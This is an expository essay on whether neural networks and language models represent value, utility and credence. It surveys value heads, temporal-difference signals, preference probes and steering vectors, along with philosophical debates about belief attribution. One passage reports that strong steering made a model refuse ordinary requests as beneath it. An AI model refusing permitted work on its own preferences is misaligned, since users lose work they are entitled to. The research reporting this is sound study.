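Utility measures how much an outcome matters to the agent, and it can differ from both reward and value. Suppose developers train a delivery robot with a reward of 1 for arriving dry and 0 for arriving wet. If it arrives dry on 70 per cent of trips, the value at departure is 0.7 (ignoring discounting). But the robot may have learned to seek out covered streets because they kept it dry in training, and it may now take long detours to use them even on cloudless days. Those detours would suggest that the robot assigns utility to covered streets, which the developers never directly rewarded.

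Whether a network needs to represent value depends on how it is trained. Reinforcement learning uses reward to adjust a network's weights, but the trained network can act well without storing reward or value. If a network has a separate output for value, training penalises errors in that output, so the network has to compute value at least approximately. A pure text predictor gets no reward, but its training text describes people and programs that pursue goals, and tracking what they expect to gain could help it predict what they do next. Any of these networks could also encode utilities of its own, though none of the training objectives requires it.

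### Networks built to output value

AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017 to play chess, shogi and Go, uses a network with two output heads. Given a position, the policy head assigns a probability to each move, and the value head outputs a number between −1 (a certain loss) and 1 (a certain win). The program played against itself, and training reduced the squared difference between the value head's output and the final result. A perfect learner would therefore output the expected result.

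AlphaZero's value head affects its moves through the search program that runs around the network. Before each move, the program searches through possible continuations, scores the positions it reaches with the value head, and averages those scores back along the moves that led there. It searches more deeply into moves that score well and plays the move it has examined most, so changing the value head's output would change its play. The same network can also play without search, by taking the move the policy head rates most probable, and in that case the program does not use the value head's output. The layers that both heads share might still carry information about value that the policy head uses, but testing this would require an intervention. Many reinforcement learning methods train a value head only to make learning more stable and leave it out of the finished system.

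Even where action depends on the value number, that number doesn't separate probability from utility. A chess position with a value of 0.4 could offer a 70 per cent chance of winning and a 30 per cent chance of losing, or a 40 per cent chance of winning and a 60 per cent chance of a draw. A player who needs only a draw to win a tournament should much prefer the second position, which has no risk of losing. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, can output separate probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss, so the results can be weighted differently for such a player. But those weights are settings in the surrounding program, and the network supplies only the probabilities.

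### Temporal-difference signals in language models

Many reinforcement learning methods learn values from the temporal-difference error, which compares an estimate of value with a slightly later one:

$$\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s).$$

Here $r$ is the reward just received and $s'$ is the new situation. If the delivery robot's value estimate falls from 0.7 to 0.4 when it detects clouds, the error is −0.3 (with $\gamma = 1$), even though no reward has arrived yet. Neuroscientists have linked similar signals to dopamine in several species.

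In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024) looked for this signal in Llama 3 70B. They had the model play a game in which it chose left or right twice and was rewarded only after the second choice, with the history of earlier rounds in the prompt. The model often found the best route. A learner that counted future rewards fitted its choices better than one that counted only the next reward. The researchers then trained sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a network's activations as combinations of a few active features chosen from a large set, and compared the features with the errors of the fitted learner. The best-matching feature had a correlation of 0.58 with those errors. Setting that feature to zero made the model play significantly worse.

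This is evidence that the model uses something like a prediction error, but other experiments in the paper make it harder to call the signal the model's own value. In one, Llama predicted the moves of a separate program learning to cross a grid. It again had features that followed values and errors, but the values were the other program's. In another, the prompt listed the steps of a random walk around a network of linked points, with no rewards. Demircan and colleagues compared the features with a learner that predicts how often it will visit each point in future. The learner's temporal-difference errors had a correlation of 0.60 with the best-matching feature, compared with 0.18 for a simple measure of surprise at the next step. Both figures are the best of many features, so the difference between them is more informative than either alone. The same kind of signal can therefore help a model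 predict a sequence without rewards.

Later work has looked for signals tied more closely to reward. *Reward Is Enough* (2025) gave Qwen3-32B its own earlier pieces of creative writing, each with a score of 1 or 10. In 29 per cent of the attention heads examined, attention to a piece was significantly correlated with its score, compared with the 5 per cent expected by chance. Some heads attended more to the high-scoring pieces and others to the low-scoring ones. These heads respond to rewards printed in the prompt, which is different from estimating future rewards.

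Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, looked for estimates of future reward by training a probe to predict, before a model began its answer, whether the answer would earn a reward of 1 for being right or 0 for being wrong. They needed fewer than 1 per cent of the numbers in a layer to make the prediction, and called these "value neurons". With this reward, however, value is the probability that the model will answer correctly, so the neurons carry the kind of signal that probes for correctness also find. They are not evidence of how much being right matters to the model. Across four models and two benchmarks, predictions from these neurons ranked a right answer above a wrong one 67 per cent of the time on average, compared with 62 per cent for predictions from the length of the question alone.

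Setting the value neurons in a single layer to zero cut a Qwen model's accuracy in mathematics from 75 per cent to between 1 and 37 per cent, depending on the layer. It barely changed factual recall in the one layer where the researchers tested that, and removing the same number of random neurons made almost no difference to accuracy in mathematics. Xu and colleagues call these results preliminary, partly because the chosen neurons may overlap with those that have unusually large activations. The drop in mathematics is also odd if these neurons carry a value signal. An agent that misjudged its prospects might abandon a promising approach, but there is no obvious reason why it should lose nearly all its ability to do mathematics.

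They also found "dopamine neurons", which predict how much each paragraph of reasoning raises or lowers the chance of success. Using these neurons to pick the best of four candidate continuations at every step gave an average accuracy of 72 per cent, compared with 66 per cent for picking at random. As in AlphaZero, a program outside the network acted on the signal.

### Probes for fitted utilities

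Mazeika and colleagues started from models' preferences. They fitted utilities to the models' forced choices between outcomes, then trained linear probes to predict each outcome's fitted utility from the activations that its description produced. In larger models, the probes' predictions accounted for the choices almost as well as the fitted utilities did. The researchers describe this as direct evidence of utility representations.

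A probe that predicts utilities from a network's activations does not by itself show that the network represents its own utilities. A description of an asteroid devastating the Earth differs from a description of a gift in many ways that a probe could use, and some of those differences correlate closely with the fitted utilities. *Uncovering Latent Human Wellbeing in LLM Embeddings* (2023) found that a single direction in some models' representations predicted human judgements of wellbeing about as well as a BERT model trained for the task. The models it examined included text encoders, which do not make choices. A utility probe might therefore be detecting how good an outcome would be for people, which a model must represent to some extent in order to predict text.

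Probes can work even on static word vectors, which represent a word by the same numbers wherever it occurs. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) averaged the vectors of all the words in a story and used the result to identify the story's emotion from a set of twelve. This was correct 41 to 51 per cent of the time, against 8 per cent for guessing, although the writer was told not to name the emotion. To show that a probe has found a preference, researchers therefore need cases where the preference changes while the description stays the same.

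### A direction that predicts and steers choices

In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) look for evaluative representations, which encode how favourable something is to the model in its current context. Representing an ice cream as good is evaluative, whereas representing it as cold is descriptive. An evaluative representation should predict what the model prefers, shift when the model's evaluation of the same thing shifts, and change the model's choices when researchers alter it.

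The researchers used 6,000 tasks, including ordinary chatbot requests, competition mathematics and harmful requests. They showed Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3.5 122B two tasks at a time, had each model choose one to complete, and used the choices to fit a utility to each task. These choices are about what the model will do next, so they are less remote than choices between imaginary states of the world. The researchers then trained a linear probe to predict the utilities from the activations at the end of each task's prompt. They call the probe's weights the preference vector.

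On new tasks, the probe's predictions correlated with the fitted utilities at 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen. On tasks from a topic left out of training entirely, the correlations were 0.83 and 0.87. A probe trained on the output of a separate text encoder did worse in every comparison, so the content of the tasks doesn't account for all of the probe's success.

The probe also followed changes in preference. After an instruction such as "You adore cheese", its scores for tasks involving cheese shifted in line with the model's choices (a correlation of about 0.95). The match was nearly as good when a task combined two subjects, such as a mathematics problem about cheese, and the prompt said that the model loved one and found the other tedious. However, the words "adore" and "tedious" could themselves raise or lower a probe's scores, so a stronger test needs a prompt that doesn't mention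 the tasks.

Gilg and colleagues used an "evil" persona, a character who enjoys cruelty and finds helping people disgusting. They paired 500 harmful requests with benign ones on the same topics, wrote a response fulfilling each request, and presented it as the model's own answer. The table shows, for Gemma, the average score of the harmful versions minus that of the benign ones.

| | Default Assistant | Evil persona |
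|---|---|---|
| Probe on Gemma's activations | −4.52 | +1.15 |
| Probe on the text encoder | −3.23 | −1.01 |

The probe was trained only on the Assistant's choices, yet under the evil persona it scored the harmful versions higher. The text encoder, given the same conversations, still scored the benign versions higher. This is the best evidence that the probe measures more than the content of the text. But the reversal occurred only in Gemma, and only when the probe was applied at the end of the model's answer. In Qwen, and at the end of the user's request in both models, the difference between the benign and harmful scores shrank towards zero but did not change sign.

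To test whether the vector affects choices, the researchers added it to Gemma's activations at the words of one task and subtracted it at the words of the other. Going from the strongest push against a task to the strongest push in its favour raised the share of choices for that task from about 1 to 99 per cent. The strongest push was only 6 per cent of the average size of the activations, and a random vector of the same size had no effect. Applying the vector to one task alone moved choices about half as much. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, an earlier report on the same work, found only a weak effect, so the result depends a good deal on how and where researchers apply the vector.

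Two further results limit what the steering shows. In a small trial on Qwen, steering with the vector at comparable strengths moved choices by at most 6 percentage points, although the vector predicted utilities even better there than in Gemma. Removing the direction from Gemma's activations left 98 to 99 per cent of its choices unchanged, fewer changes than removing a random direction caused. The vector can therefore control Gemma's choices when used for steering, but it evidently isn't necessary for them. The researchers suggest that other directions carry enough of the same information, but they also allow that a single direction may be too small a part of the activations for its removal to matter.

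### Transfer between personas

Gilg and colleagues tested whether different personas in Gemma share a way of representing preferences. They compared the Assistant with six prompted personas, among them a mathematician, a slacker and the evil character. If each persona had its own way of representing preferences, a probe trained on the Assistant should work on another persona only as far as the two shared tastes. The evil persona's utilities had a correlation of −0.15 with the Assistant's, so a probe that had learned only the Assistant's tastes should have scored about −0.15 on the evil persona, but the Assistant's probe scored +0.24 when applied to that persona's activations. In all 42 combinations of training on one of the seven characters and testing on another, the probe did better than the similarity of their tastes would explain.

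Steering transferred more strongly. Steering with the vector trained only on the Assistant raised the share of choices for the steered task from about 5 to 95 per cent on average across the six personas.

The shared part of the representation is limited, however. A correlation of 0.24 accounts for only 6 per cent of the variation in the evil persona's utilities. When a probe was trained on one non-Assistant persona and tested on another, its predictions correlated more strongly with the tastes of the training persona (0.67) than with those of the test persona (0.43). Training on four personas instead of one, with the same number of tasks, raised the average correlation from 0.49 to 0.71, which suggests that variety helps a probe find what the personas have in common.

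Probes give mixed results on personas created by training rather than by a prompt. In Llama 3.1 8B, a probe trained on the ordinary model beat the similarity baseline for all eleven fine-tuned characters. But when Qwen was trained to be a sadist, probes barely transferred between personas, with correlations of −0.10 from the Assistant to the sadist and 0.05 in the other direction. Probes trained and tested on the same character reached 0.94 and 0.71, so both sets of preferences were readable, though training had apparently given the sadist a partly different representation.

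### Preference, compliance or approval

A persona prompt is an instruction, so a vector that follows the persona's preferences could encode compliance with the prompt. Gilg and colleagues give several reasons to doubt this. The probe was trained without persona prompts. Under the evil persona, steering on a benign task made the model choose that task, whereas stronger compliance should have made it choose the harmful one. Steering also worked almost as well when the persona prompt came in an earlier turn.

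These results count against the vector being a general setting for obedience, but it may still mark a particular task as the one the user wants done. The researchers added it at the words of one task, so a model that chose that task could have been complying with what the user seemed to want, even if the persona prompt favored a different choice. They acknowledge that they can't rule out every explanation based on instruction-following or on how much a task stands out. Such explanations poorly explain one result, though. Adding the vector strongly during ordinary requests to the Assistant made it assert preferences of its own and refuse work as beneath it.

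It is harder to rule out that the probe measures general approval, because it scored true statements higher than false ones even though it had learned only from choices between tasks. In *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, Lu, Song and Wang (2025) found a single direction in Qwen 2.5 14B that seems to combine "good" with "true". They recorded the model's activations while it supported or opposed 175 statements about values, and took the direction along which the activations varied most. Scores along this direction had a correlation of 0.995 with scores along a direction for the truth of statements such as "a comes before b". Pushing the activations along it changed the model's verdicts on both facts and values, and the model invented reasons for the new verdicts. To justify putting "ice" before "house", for example, it wrote that "i" comes before "h"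 in the alphabet.

Such a direction might partly encode that the model is about to answer "yes", since all of these tasks ask it to agree or disagree. That explanation is less plausible for the probe of Gilg and colleagues, which they applied to task descriptions without any such question. The probe's scores for true statements also do not show whether it measures approval or preference. In one version of that test, the prompt asked the model to say the statement, and an honest Assistant may prefer being asked to say true things. When a prompt described Gemma as a compulsive liar, false statements scored higher than true ones, so if the vector encodes approval, it encodes the current persona's approval.

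Judging a task to be good is close to preferring it, but one can occur without the other. A slacker may approve of an elegant proof and still choose the one-line question. Steering can't easily distinguish the two, because anything that makes a task seem better is likely to make the model choose it. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) built vectors for 171 emotions from stories that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had written, and applied some of them while the model chose between activities. These vectors are not utility functions, but they shifted the model's choices as a utility would. The "blissful" vector raised the activities' Elo ratings by 212 points on average, which on the usual version of that scale would turn an even choice into a 77 per cent preference. The "hostile" vector lowered the ratings by 303 points.

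Researchers also dispute what the emotion vectors encode. *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (2026) argues that a vector built from stories about an emotion will encode whatever accompanies that emotion, such as the kind of situation the character is in. The persona experiments partly answer this objection for the preference vector, because the scores reversed while the requests and responses stayed the same. The most defensible reading is that Gemma has a direction for how well something suits the character it is playing. This leaves open whether such a preference belongs to the character or to the network.

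### Whether any of these signals combines with probability

A network that used utilities would not only rank tasks but also give the same prize less weight when it was less likely. In their lottery tests, Mazeika and colleagues compared fitted utilities with each other but did not examine activations. In the preference vector experiments, choosing a task meant doing it, so the choices did not involve probability.

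Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025), in *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models by Aligning Behavioral and Neural Representations*, found a direction in Gemma 2 9B's activations that predicted how attractive the model found a gamble. They offered the model pairs of gambles with different probabilities of paying $0, $50 and $100. After each choice, they kept the winner and replaced the loser with a random new gamble. They took the kinds of gamble that won most often over 3,000 rounds to be the ones the model found most attractive. Adding a vector in the direction they found to the model's activations made it choose risky options more often, such as an 80 per cent chance of $4,000 over a certain $3,000, and subtracting the vector made it choose them less often.

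But the attractiveness of a gamble combines its prizes with their probabilities, just as the walker's 7 for leaving the umbrella at home combined a credence with a utility. The part of the network that Zhu and colleagues intervene on could represent the gamble's overall value, or a taste for risk, without separately representing the value of the $100.

*Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* (2026) uses a simpler lottery, a choice between 50 tokens for certain and a 50 per cent chance of a larger prize. It measures steering by the switching point, the prize at which the model chooses the gamble half the time. An agent that maximised its expected number of tokens would switch at 100. If steering moved the switching point to 125, the model might now be treating a 50 per cent chance as 40 per cent, since $0.4 \times 125 = 50$. Or its utility for tokens might have flattened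 to roughly the number of tokens raised to the power 0.76, which gives the same switching point. Gambles with a 50 per cent chance can't distinguish these explanations, but adding one with a 25 per cent chance would. The model would switch at 250 tokens if it still discounted every chance by a fifth, and at about 312 if it had the flatter utility.

None of the studies discussed here has tested whether an internal signal of value combines with probability as a utility would. The preference vector would be a good candidate for such a test. A researcher could offer Gemma a choice between doing one task for certain and entering a draw that gives a second task with probability $p$ and a dull one otherwise. If steering on the description of the second task raises its utility by $\Delta$, the expected utility of the draw should rise by $p\Delta$, so the effect should be five times as large when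 the second task is certain as when its chance is 20 per cent. If the vector only marks the words of the description with approval, steering would make the draw more appealing by about the same amount whatever the chance. The steering would have to be weak, because at full strength the vector already decides nearly every choice. The researcher would also have to ask Gemma how likely the draw was to give the second task, since a vector that raised this estimate would be changing a credence as well.

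## Whether attributing beliefs and utilities to networks is justified

Suppose steering Gemma with the preference vector made the draw more appealing in exact proportion to the chance of getting the second task. Philosophers would still disagree about whether Gemma had a utility for that task. Some would say it did as long as the attribution predicted Gemma's choices. Others would say it depends on what inside the network caused those choices, or on what training had selected the network to do. The same disagreement arises for credences, and a researcher's position on it determines which experiments count as evidence.

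### What researchers mean by a model's confidence

Keeling and Street think researchers mean it literally when they say that a model is 75 per cent confident. In their view, the statement isn't shorthand for a token probability, because researchers apply it to claims about all sorts of subjects, not only to claims about which word comes next. Nor does it just mean that the model can produce a useful number. If it did, any well-calibrated output would satisfy researchers, but many want models to be honest about their own confidence and worry about a model that merely imitates a calibrated person. That worry makes sense only if the model has a real level of confidence to misreport.

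Keeling and Street also think that researchers who attribute credences to a model mean a psychological state that helps to cause behaviour, because the evidence researchers offered in 2024 consisted of reports and repeated answers, not choices. This no longer describes the whole field. Yamin and colleagues test beliefs against diagnoses, and Wilder considers it productive to attribute beliefs to any system that behaves coherently enough by the standards of a rational agent. Someone who attributes beliefs only in Wilder's sense would not be mistaken even if the network contained no variable for credence.

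The case that language models have credences is an inference to the best explanation. A model can move around a simulated environment by typing "move left" and "move right", and then describe the layout. Degrees of confidence about the layout would explain this, but so might learned patterns in text about directions. Probes that detect truth add only a little evidence, since Keeling and Street point out that a network whose desires happened to correlate with the truth would pass the same test. This worry was hypothetical in 2024, but a probe that Gilg and colleagues later trained on Gemma's choices between tasks scored true statements higher than false ones, so credences and desires are easy to confuse in practice. Keeling and Street call the existence of credences plausible and the evidence inconclusive. Later experiments that steered models' confidence have strengthened the case by showing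 that something like confidence affects whether a model answers.

Even if credences exist, current methods may measure them badly. A model's stated number is randomly sampled, so one report can miss the credence by chance. If the question is repeated, the result depends on settings the user controls, such as temperature, a number that divides the model's scores before the softmax. A model that answers "yes" 70 per cent of the time at a temperature of 1 will do so 84 per cent of the time at 0.5 and 60 per cent of the time at 2, though changing the temperature presumably doesn't change its credence. Keeling and Street suggest using a temperature of 1 and sampling from the full distribution, because these settings match how the model was trained. This makes the choice less arbitrary, but they admit that nobody has explained why the resulting frequency should equal a credence, and the model that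 learned to always guess "heads" would still do so at these settings.

They also reject the assent ratio with which Hofweber and colleagues define credence. The ratio ignores answers such as "probably" and "unlikely", which express attitudes to a proposition just as "yes" and "no" do. Suppose one model answers "yes" with probability 0.05, "no" with 0.15 and "probably" with 0.80. A second model gives the same probabilities to "yes" and "no", but 0.80 to "probably not". The ratio assigns both a credence of 0.25. Hofweber and colleagues leave out hedged answers on purpose, because they think a model's hedges ought to match its credence, and counting hedges in the definition of credence would guarantee part of that match. This is a good reason to measure hedges and credence separately, but it doesn't show that the "yes" and "no" answers, which are only a fifth of the total in this example, measure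 credence well.

### Whether a network can be at fault for incoherence

Incoherence is a fault only in something that ought to be coherent. Hofweber and colleagues distinguish an irrational person, who breaks the norms of rationality, from an arational toaster, to which those norms don't apply. They argue that the norms apply to a language model if its internal states aim at truth. A state aims at truth if being false is enough to make it defective, as it is for a belief but not for imagining that you are the head chef of a French restaurant.

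Pre-training selects internal states for how well they help predict text. A state that represented the world falsely but improved the predictions would still be performing its function, so on this view it isn't a belief. Post-training that rewards truthful answers can give the states a new function and so turn them into beliefs.

An argument by James Joyce gives a model that aims at truth a reason to be coherent. Suppose the model has a credence of 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain. Its total squared error is $0.4^2 + 0.6^2 = 0.52$ whether or not it rains, while credences of 0.5 and 0.5 would have an error of 0.50 either way. Joyce proved that any incoherent set of credences has a coherent alternative that is closer to the truth in every possible case. A pure text predictor has no such reason to be coherent, because it is supposed to predict what people write, and the people who wrote its training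 text contradict one another.

On this account, whether a model has beliefs depends on its history, which may not show in its behaviour or activations. Hofweber and colleagues allow that a model trained only on true text could have beliefs if the developers selected the text for its truth, but not if the text was true by luck. One of two identical networks could therefore have beliefs while the other had none. The account also fits poorly with the calibration results. Reinforcement learning is supposed to direct a model towards truth, but it often makes the model's confidence less accurate. Hofweber and colleagues concede the related problem that human raters can reward only what they think is true.

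In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) also tie representation to selection, but they reach a different conclusion about pre-training. They argue that representing the world helps a model predict text about it, so training can select for states that represent the world. If they are right, even a model that has only been pre-trained can represent the weather, although representing something is not enough for believing it.

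### Predicting behaviour and explaining it

According to interpretationism, a system has beliefs and desires if attributing them predicts its behaviour well enough. In Dennett's version, an observer works out what the system ought to believe and want, given its situation and purposes, and predicts that it will act accordingly. Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman apply this view to language models. Beckmann and Butlin (2026) explain in *Where is the Mind?* that Goldstein and Lederman look for coherent and fairly simple sets of beliefs and desires that predict an entity's behaviour. The simplicity requirement excludes ad hoc desires, such as a special utility for carrying umbrellas on Tuesdays.

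An as-if claim leaves open whether a system really has credences, but an interpretationist thinks it does have them if attributing them predicts its behaviour well enough. A simple rule about cards and codes predicts a cash machine as well as treating it as a bank teller would, so interpretationism doesn't have to attribute a teller's beliefs to it. DeVita, in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*, still objects that the view attributes mental states to too many artificial systems. Ned Block's imaginary conversation machine is a hard case because its behaviour would support as many attributions as a person's, even though it looks up every reply in a table of all possible exchanges. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, point out that language models are not such machines, because they produce text that was not in their training data and can memorise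 only a limited amount. Block's example is therefore a problem for interpretationism, but it doesn't show that the theory is wrong about any existing network.

Representationalists require an internal state that represents a proposition and plays the right part in causing behaviour. Goldstein and Levinstein's main example is Othello-GPT, a transformer trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello. A probe identified whether each square was black, white or empty from the network's activations, with an error rate of 1.7 per cent. When researchers edited the activations to change a square, the network's predicted moves changed to suit the altered board. Millière and Buckner add a test for misrepresentation: when a model makes a mistake, the probe should show a wrong value, and correcting that value should correct the output. For example, if a model wrongly advised against taking an umbrella,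 a researcher could check whether its internal probability of rain was too low and whether raising it fixed the advice.

Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that language models represent the world, but they leave open whether these representations guide action stably enough to be beliefs. They expect representationalists to settle this more easily than interpretationists, because researchers can observe everything inside a network. *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) argues that internal methods are too fragile to settle it and that research should start from behaviour. An experiment on a small transformer gives this view some support, since regression recovered an almost perfect fractal from directions in its activations that barely affected its outputs. But researchers discovered how small the effect was by changing the activations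 and observing the outputs, so the best internal experiments already depend on behaviour.

### The same results under different views

Smolin and Wilder found that one number per case predicts much of what the strongest models report and decide. An interpretationist can conclude that these models have credences about the cases. A representationalist can't conclude this yet, because nobody has identified a variable in the models' activations that encodes the number, and the models might calculate a fresh answer every time. Hofweber and colleagues would first need to know whether post-training rewarded truthfulness. All three positions are compatible with the study's measurements.

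The verdicts are reversed for the small transformers that track a hidden Markov process. Goldstein and Levinstein say that these networks in effect represent credences about the hidden state, and the later interventions give representationalists better grounds to agree. Most interpretationists, however, attribute beliefs and desires only together, because they take a belief to be whatever would make an agent's actions satisfy its desires. A network that only predicts the next token from a vocabulary of three has no desires for them to attribute, except perhaps an artificial desire to predict well.

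Murray Shanahan and colleagues proposed a more sceptical reading of chat assistants in 2023, in which a language model plays a character without itself holding the character's beliefs. In one example, a model playing twenty questions says that it has thought of an object. If the user asks it to reveal the object and then regenerates the reply, the model may name a different object that also fits its earlier answers, because it had never settled on one. A model could likewise produce a probability of 0.3 to suit the conversation, without having held any credence before the question. This explanation is harder to defend when the probability a model reports in one conversation predicts its decisions in others, as it does for the strongest models, but they could still be deriving similar answers from the same case description.

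Shanahan also stresses that small changes to a prompt can produce very different behaviour. Goldstein and Levinstein consider this potentially the most serious threat to attributing beliefs and desires. They suggest that each conversation might create a separate agent, so the agent in a chess conversation could want to win and have no desires about a poem the model wrote the day before. This reply works only if agents are not divided too finely. If every rewording of a prompt created a new agent, no behaviour would count as inconsistent, and knowing an agent's beliefs would help us predict almost nothing.

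Their alternative is that a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, produces the varied behaviour. Zhou and Ackerman's experiments fit this quite well, since asking models to make an effort improved their work while promising them a preferred outcome did not. But a desire to please the user would be a different utility function from the one researchers fitted to choices about kayaks and human lives.

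### Quasi-beliefs and the search for a neutral word

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers proposes a way to set this dispute aside. A system has a quasi-belief that it will rain if an observer could reasonably interpret its behaviour as that of something that believes it will rain. The definition copies the interpretationist account of belief but takes no position on whether a quasi-belief is a belief. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that philosophers must eventually decide. He is right for some purposes. If the satisfaction of desires matters morally, for example, it matters whether a model has desires or only quasi-desires. But predicting a model's diagnoses doesn't require settling the question.

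The prefix "quasi-" doesn't solve any measurement problem, though. A researcher who reports a quasi-credence of 0.3 still has to explain why it isn't 0.16, and why it should stay the same when the question is reworded. Chalmers thinks that a core of consistent behaviour is enough for many quasi-beliefs, and that models may lack quasi-beliefs on subjects where they behave inconsistently. Researchers still have to test whether a particular credence belongs to that core.

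Changing the vocabulary doesn't help, as Jessica Hullman illustrates in her satirical dialogue *A decision theorist walks into a seminar*. A speaker tries to present a study of language models making medical decisions, and the audience objects to the word "beliefs". The audience then objects that "subjective distributions" implies a subject and "risk representations" implies feelings, and it rejects "pseudo-probability vectors" too, until the speaker runs out of time. In the discussion below the post, Hullman argues that decision theorists call any agent's elicited probabilities a "belief distribution", and nobody complains when the agent is idealised. She says she isn't recommending casual talk of beliefs.

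A stronger objection than those about the word "belief" is that the numbers a network reports as probabilities may not behave like probabilities. This can be tested, and renaming the numbers would not fix a model that fails. Defining a belief as a reported probability, whatever mechanism produces it, would answer most of the other objections and allow researchers to keep using the word.

### Who holds the belief or preference

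If a language model has credences, it is unclear what exactly has them. The obvious candidate is the model itself, defined by its architecture and weights. Beckmann and Butlin report Chalmers's objections that the weights don't change during a conversation, whereas the apparent beliefs do, and that the same weights produce very different behaviour in different contexts. The hardware isn't a good candidate either, since one chip can serve many conversations at once and a single conversation can move between data centres.

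Chalmers and others therefore focus on the conversation. One option is the virtual instance, which is a model running on one conversation, whatever hardware it uses. Because some services switch models partway through a conversation, Chalmers prefers the thread, a series of virtual instances that handle the same conversation in turn.

The philosopher Jonathan Birch argues that nothing persists from one step of a conversation to the next except the transcript and the similarity of the weights, so the lasting conversation partner is an illusion. Beckmann and Butlin answer that attention carries much richer information forward. When Llama 3 70B produces the 101st token of a text, it can draw on 64,000 connections to earlier positions (8 heads in each of 80 layers, for 100 positions), each carrying 128 numbers. They take this to favour the virtual instance over the thread. However, the same model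 could recompute these numbers from the transcript, so they add no information to what Birch already allows. Still, earlier processing directly shapes later processing through these connections, and that may be enough for a belief to persist.

Beckmann and Butlin also defend two persona-based candidates for the bearer of beliefs and utilities, a persona within one conversation and a persona wherever the model produces it. The choice of bearer affects how we should interpret experiments that compare separate conversations. A report in one conversation and a conflicting decision in another are incoherent if the bearer is the Assistant persona wherever it appears, but not if it is the virtual instance.

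Preferences vary more between personas than many beliefs do. Many of Gemma's preferences between tasks reversed when it played the evil character, but playing a villain is no reason for a model's beliefs about where Paris is to change. The preference vector transferred partially between personas, which suggests that personas share some of the network's mechanism for forming preferences, while each persona determines much of what is preferred. One could then attribute many credences to the model and most utilities to the character. But expected utility theory requires both to belong to the same agent, so researchers would have to test a persona's utilities together with the credences that guide that persona.

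### The dispute over value in the brain

Neuroscientists have had a similar argument about animals. In 2006, Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad reported recordings from the orbitofrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain, while monkeys chose between different amounts of two juices. They used the choices to infer how much of one juice was worth a given amount of the other. Some neurons' activity followed the value of one of the offers on this scale, and others followed the value of the juice the monkey chose. These signals did not depend on where the offers appeared or how the monkey moved to choose. Padoa-Schioppa and Assad concluded that the neurons encode economic value.

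Benjamin Hayden and Yael Niv disputed this interpretation in 2021, arguing that the brain may not, by default, represent value on a single numerical scale and use that value to choose. Economists infer value from choices, so an animal's choices can fit a value function even if its brain doesn't compute one. The animal could instead use heuristics, or learn directly which action to take in each situation. Neurons whose activity correlates with value might then encode something else that varies with it.

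The possibility that actions are learned directly is a stronger objection for language models than for brains, because reinforcement learning can adjust the probabilities of a model's answers without any value signal inside the finished network. As in brains, a signal that looks like utility may also be something correlated with it. A probe for fitted utilities may detect what is good for people, or what the current character would approve of. Because a language model has learned to predict the choices of many other agents, it may also represent their values instead of its own, which is less likely in a monkey choosing juice.

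Some arguments for attributing utilities to animals apply less well to networks. An animal has to weigh food against safety and rest, so it benefits from a brain that values them on a common scale. Predicting text doesn't create this need, and post-training may reward good answers about food and safety without requiring a trade-off between them.

The practical obstacles to finding a common scale of value, if there is one, are much smaller in a network than in a monkey's brain. Neuroscientists record from a small share of the monkey's neurons and can never repeat a choice in exactly the same brain state. Researchers who study a network with open weights can record every activation, rerun the same input and change activations along one direction at a time.

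### Why the case for utilities is weaker

Training rewards a network for assigning accurate probabilities to text but doesn't require it to have utilities of its own. Researchers can also check a network's forecasts against what happens in the world, but they can't check its utilities this way.

Attributing desires to a model is also difficult because its goals often come from users or designers. Goldstein and Levinstein think that coding agents, which break a task into steps, test their work and revise their plans, behave much as if they had desires. But the user sets the goal, and a new session usually starts without any memory of the last one. Millière and Buckner describe Patrick Butlin's stricter standard, which requires an agent with desires to use its goals in practical reasoning and to have acquired a coherent set of them through learning. Most agents built on language models don't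 meet this standard because their designers specify their goals.

People get many of their goals from evolution and upbringing, so a goal's outside origin doesn't settle whether a network really has it. How easily the goal can be replaced matters more. A sentence in a prompt can make a model treat a missed illness as ten times worse than a false alarm, and another sentence can reverse the ratio. New evidence in a prompt should also change a model's credence, but in that case there is a right answer about how much.

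A representationalist can accept this difference and attribute credences to a model while doubting that it has utilities. An interpretationist can't do so as easily, because choices reveal a belief only in combination with a desire. The experiments whose prompts specify how bad each error is partly solve this problem. The stated penalties can stand in for the model's desires during the task, so its decisions can be evidence of a credence even if it has no lasting preferences of its own.
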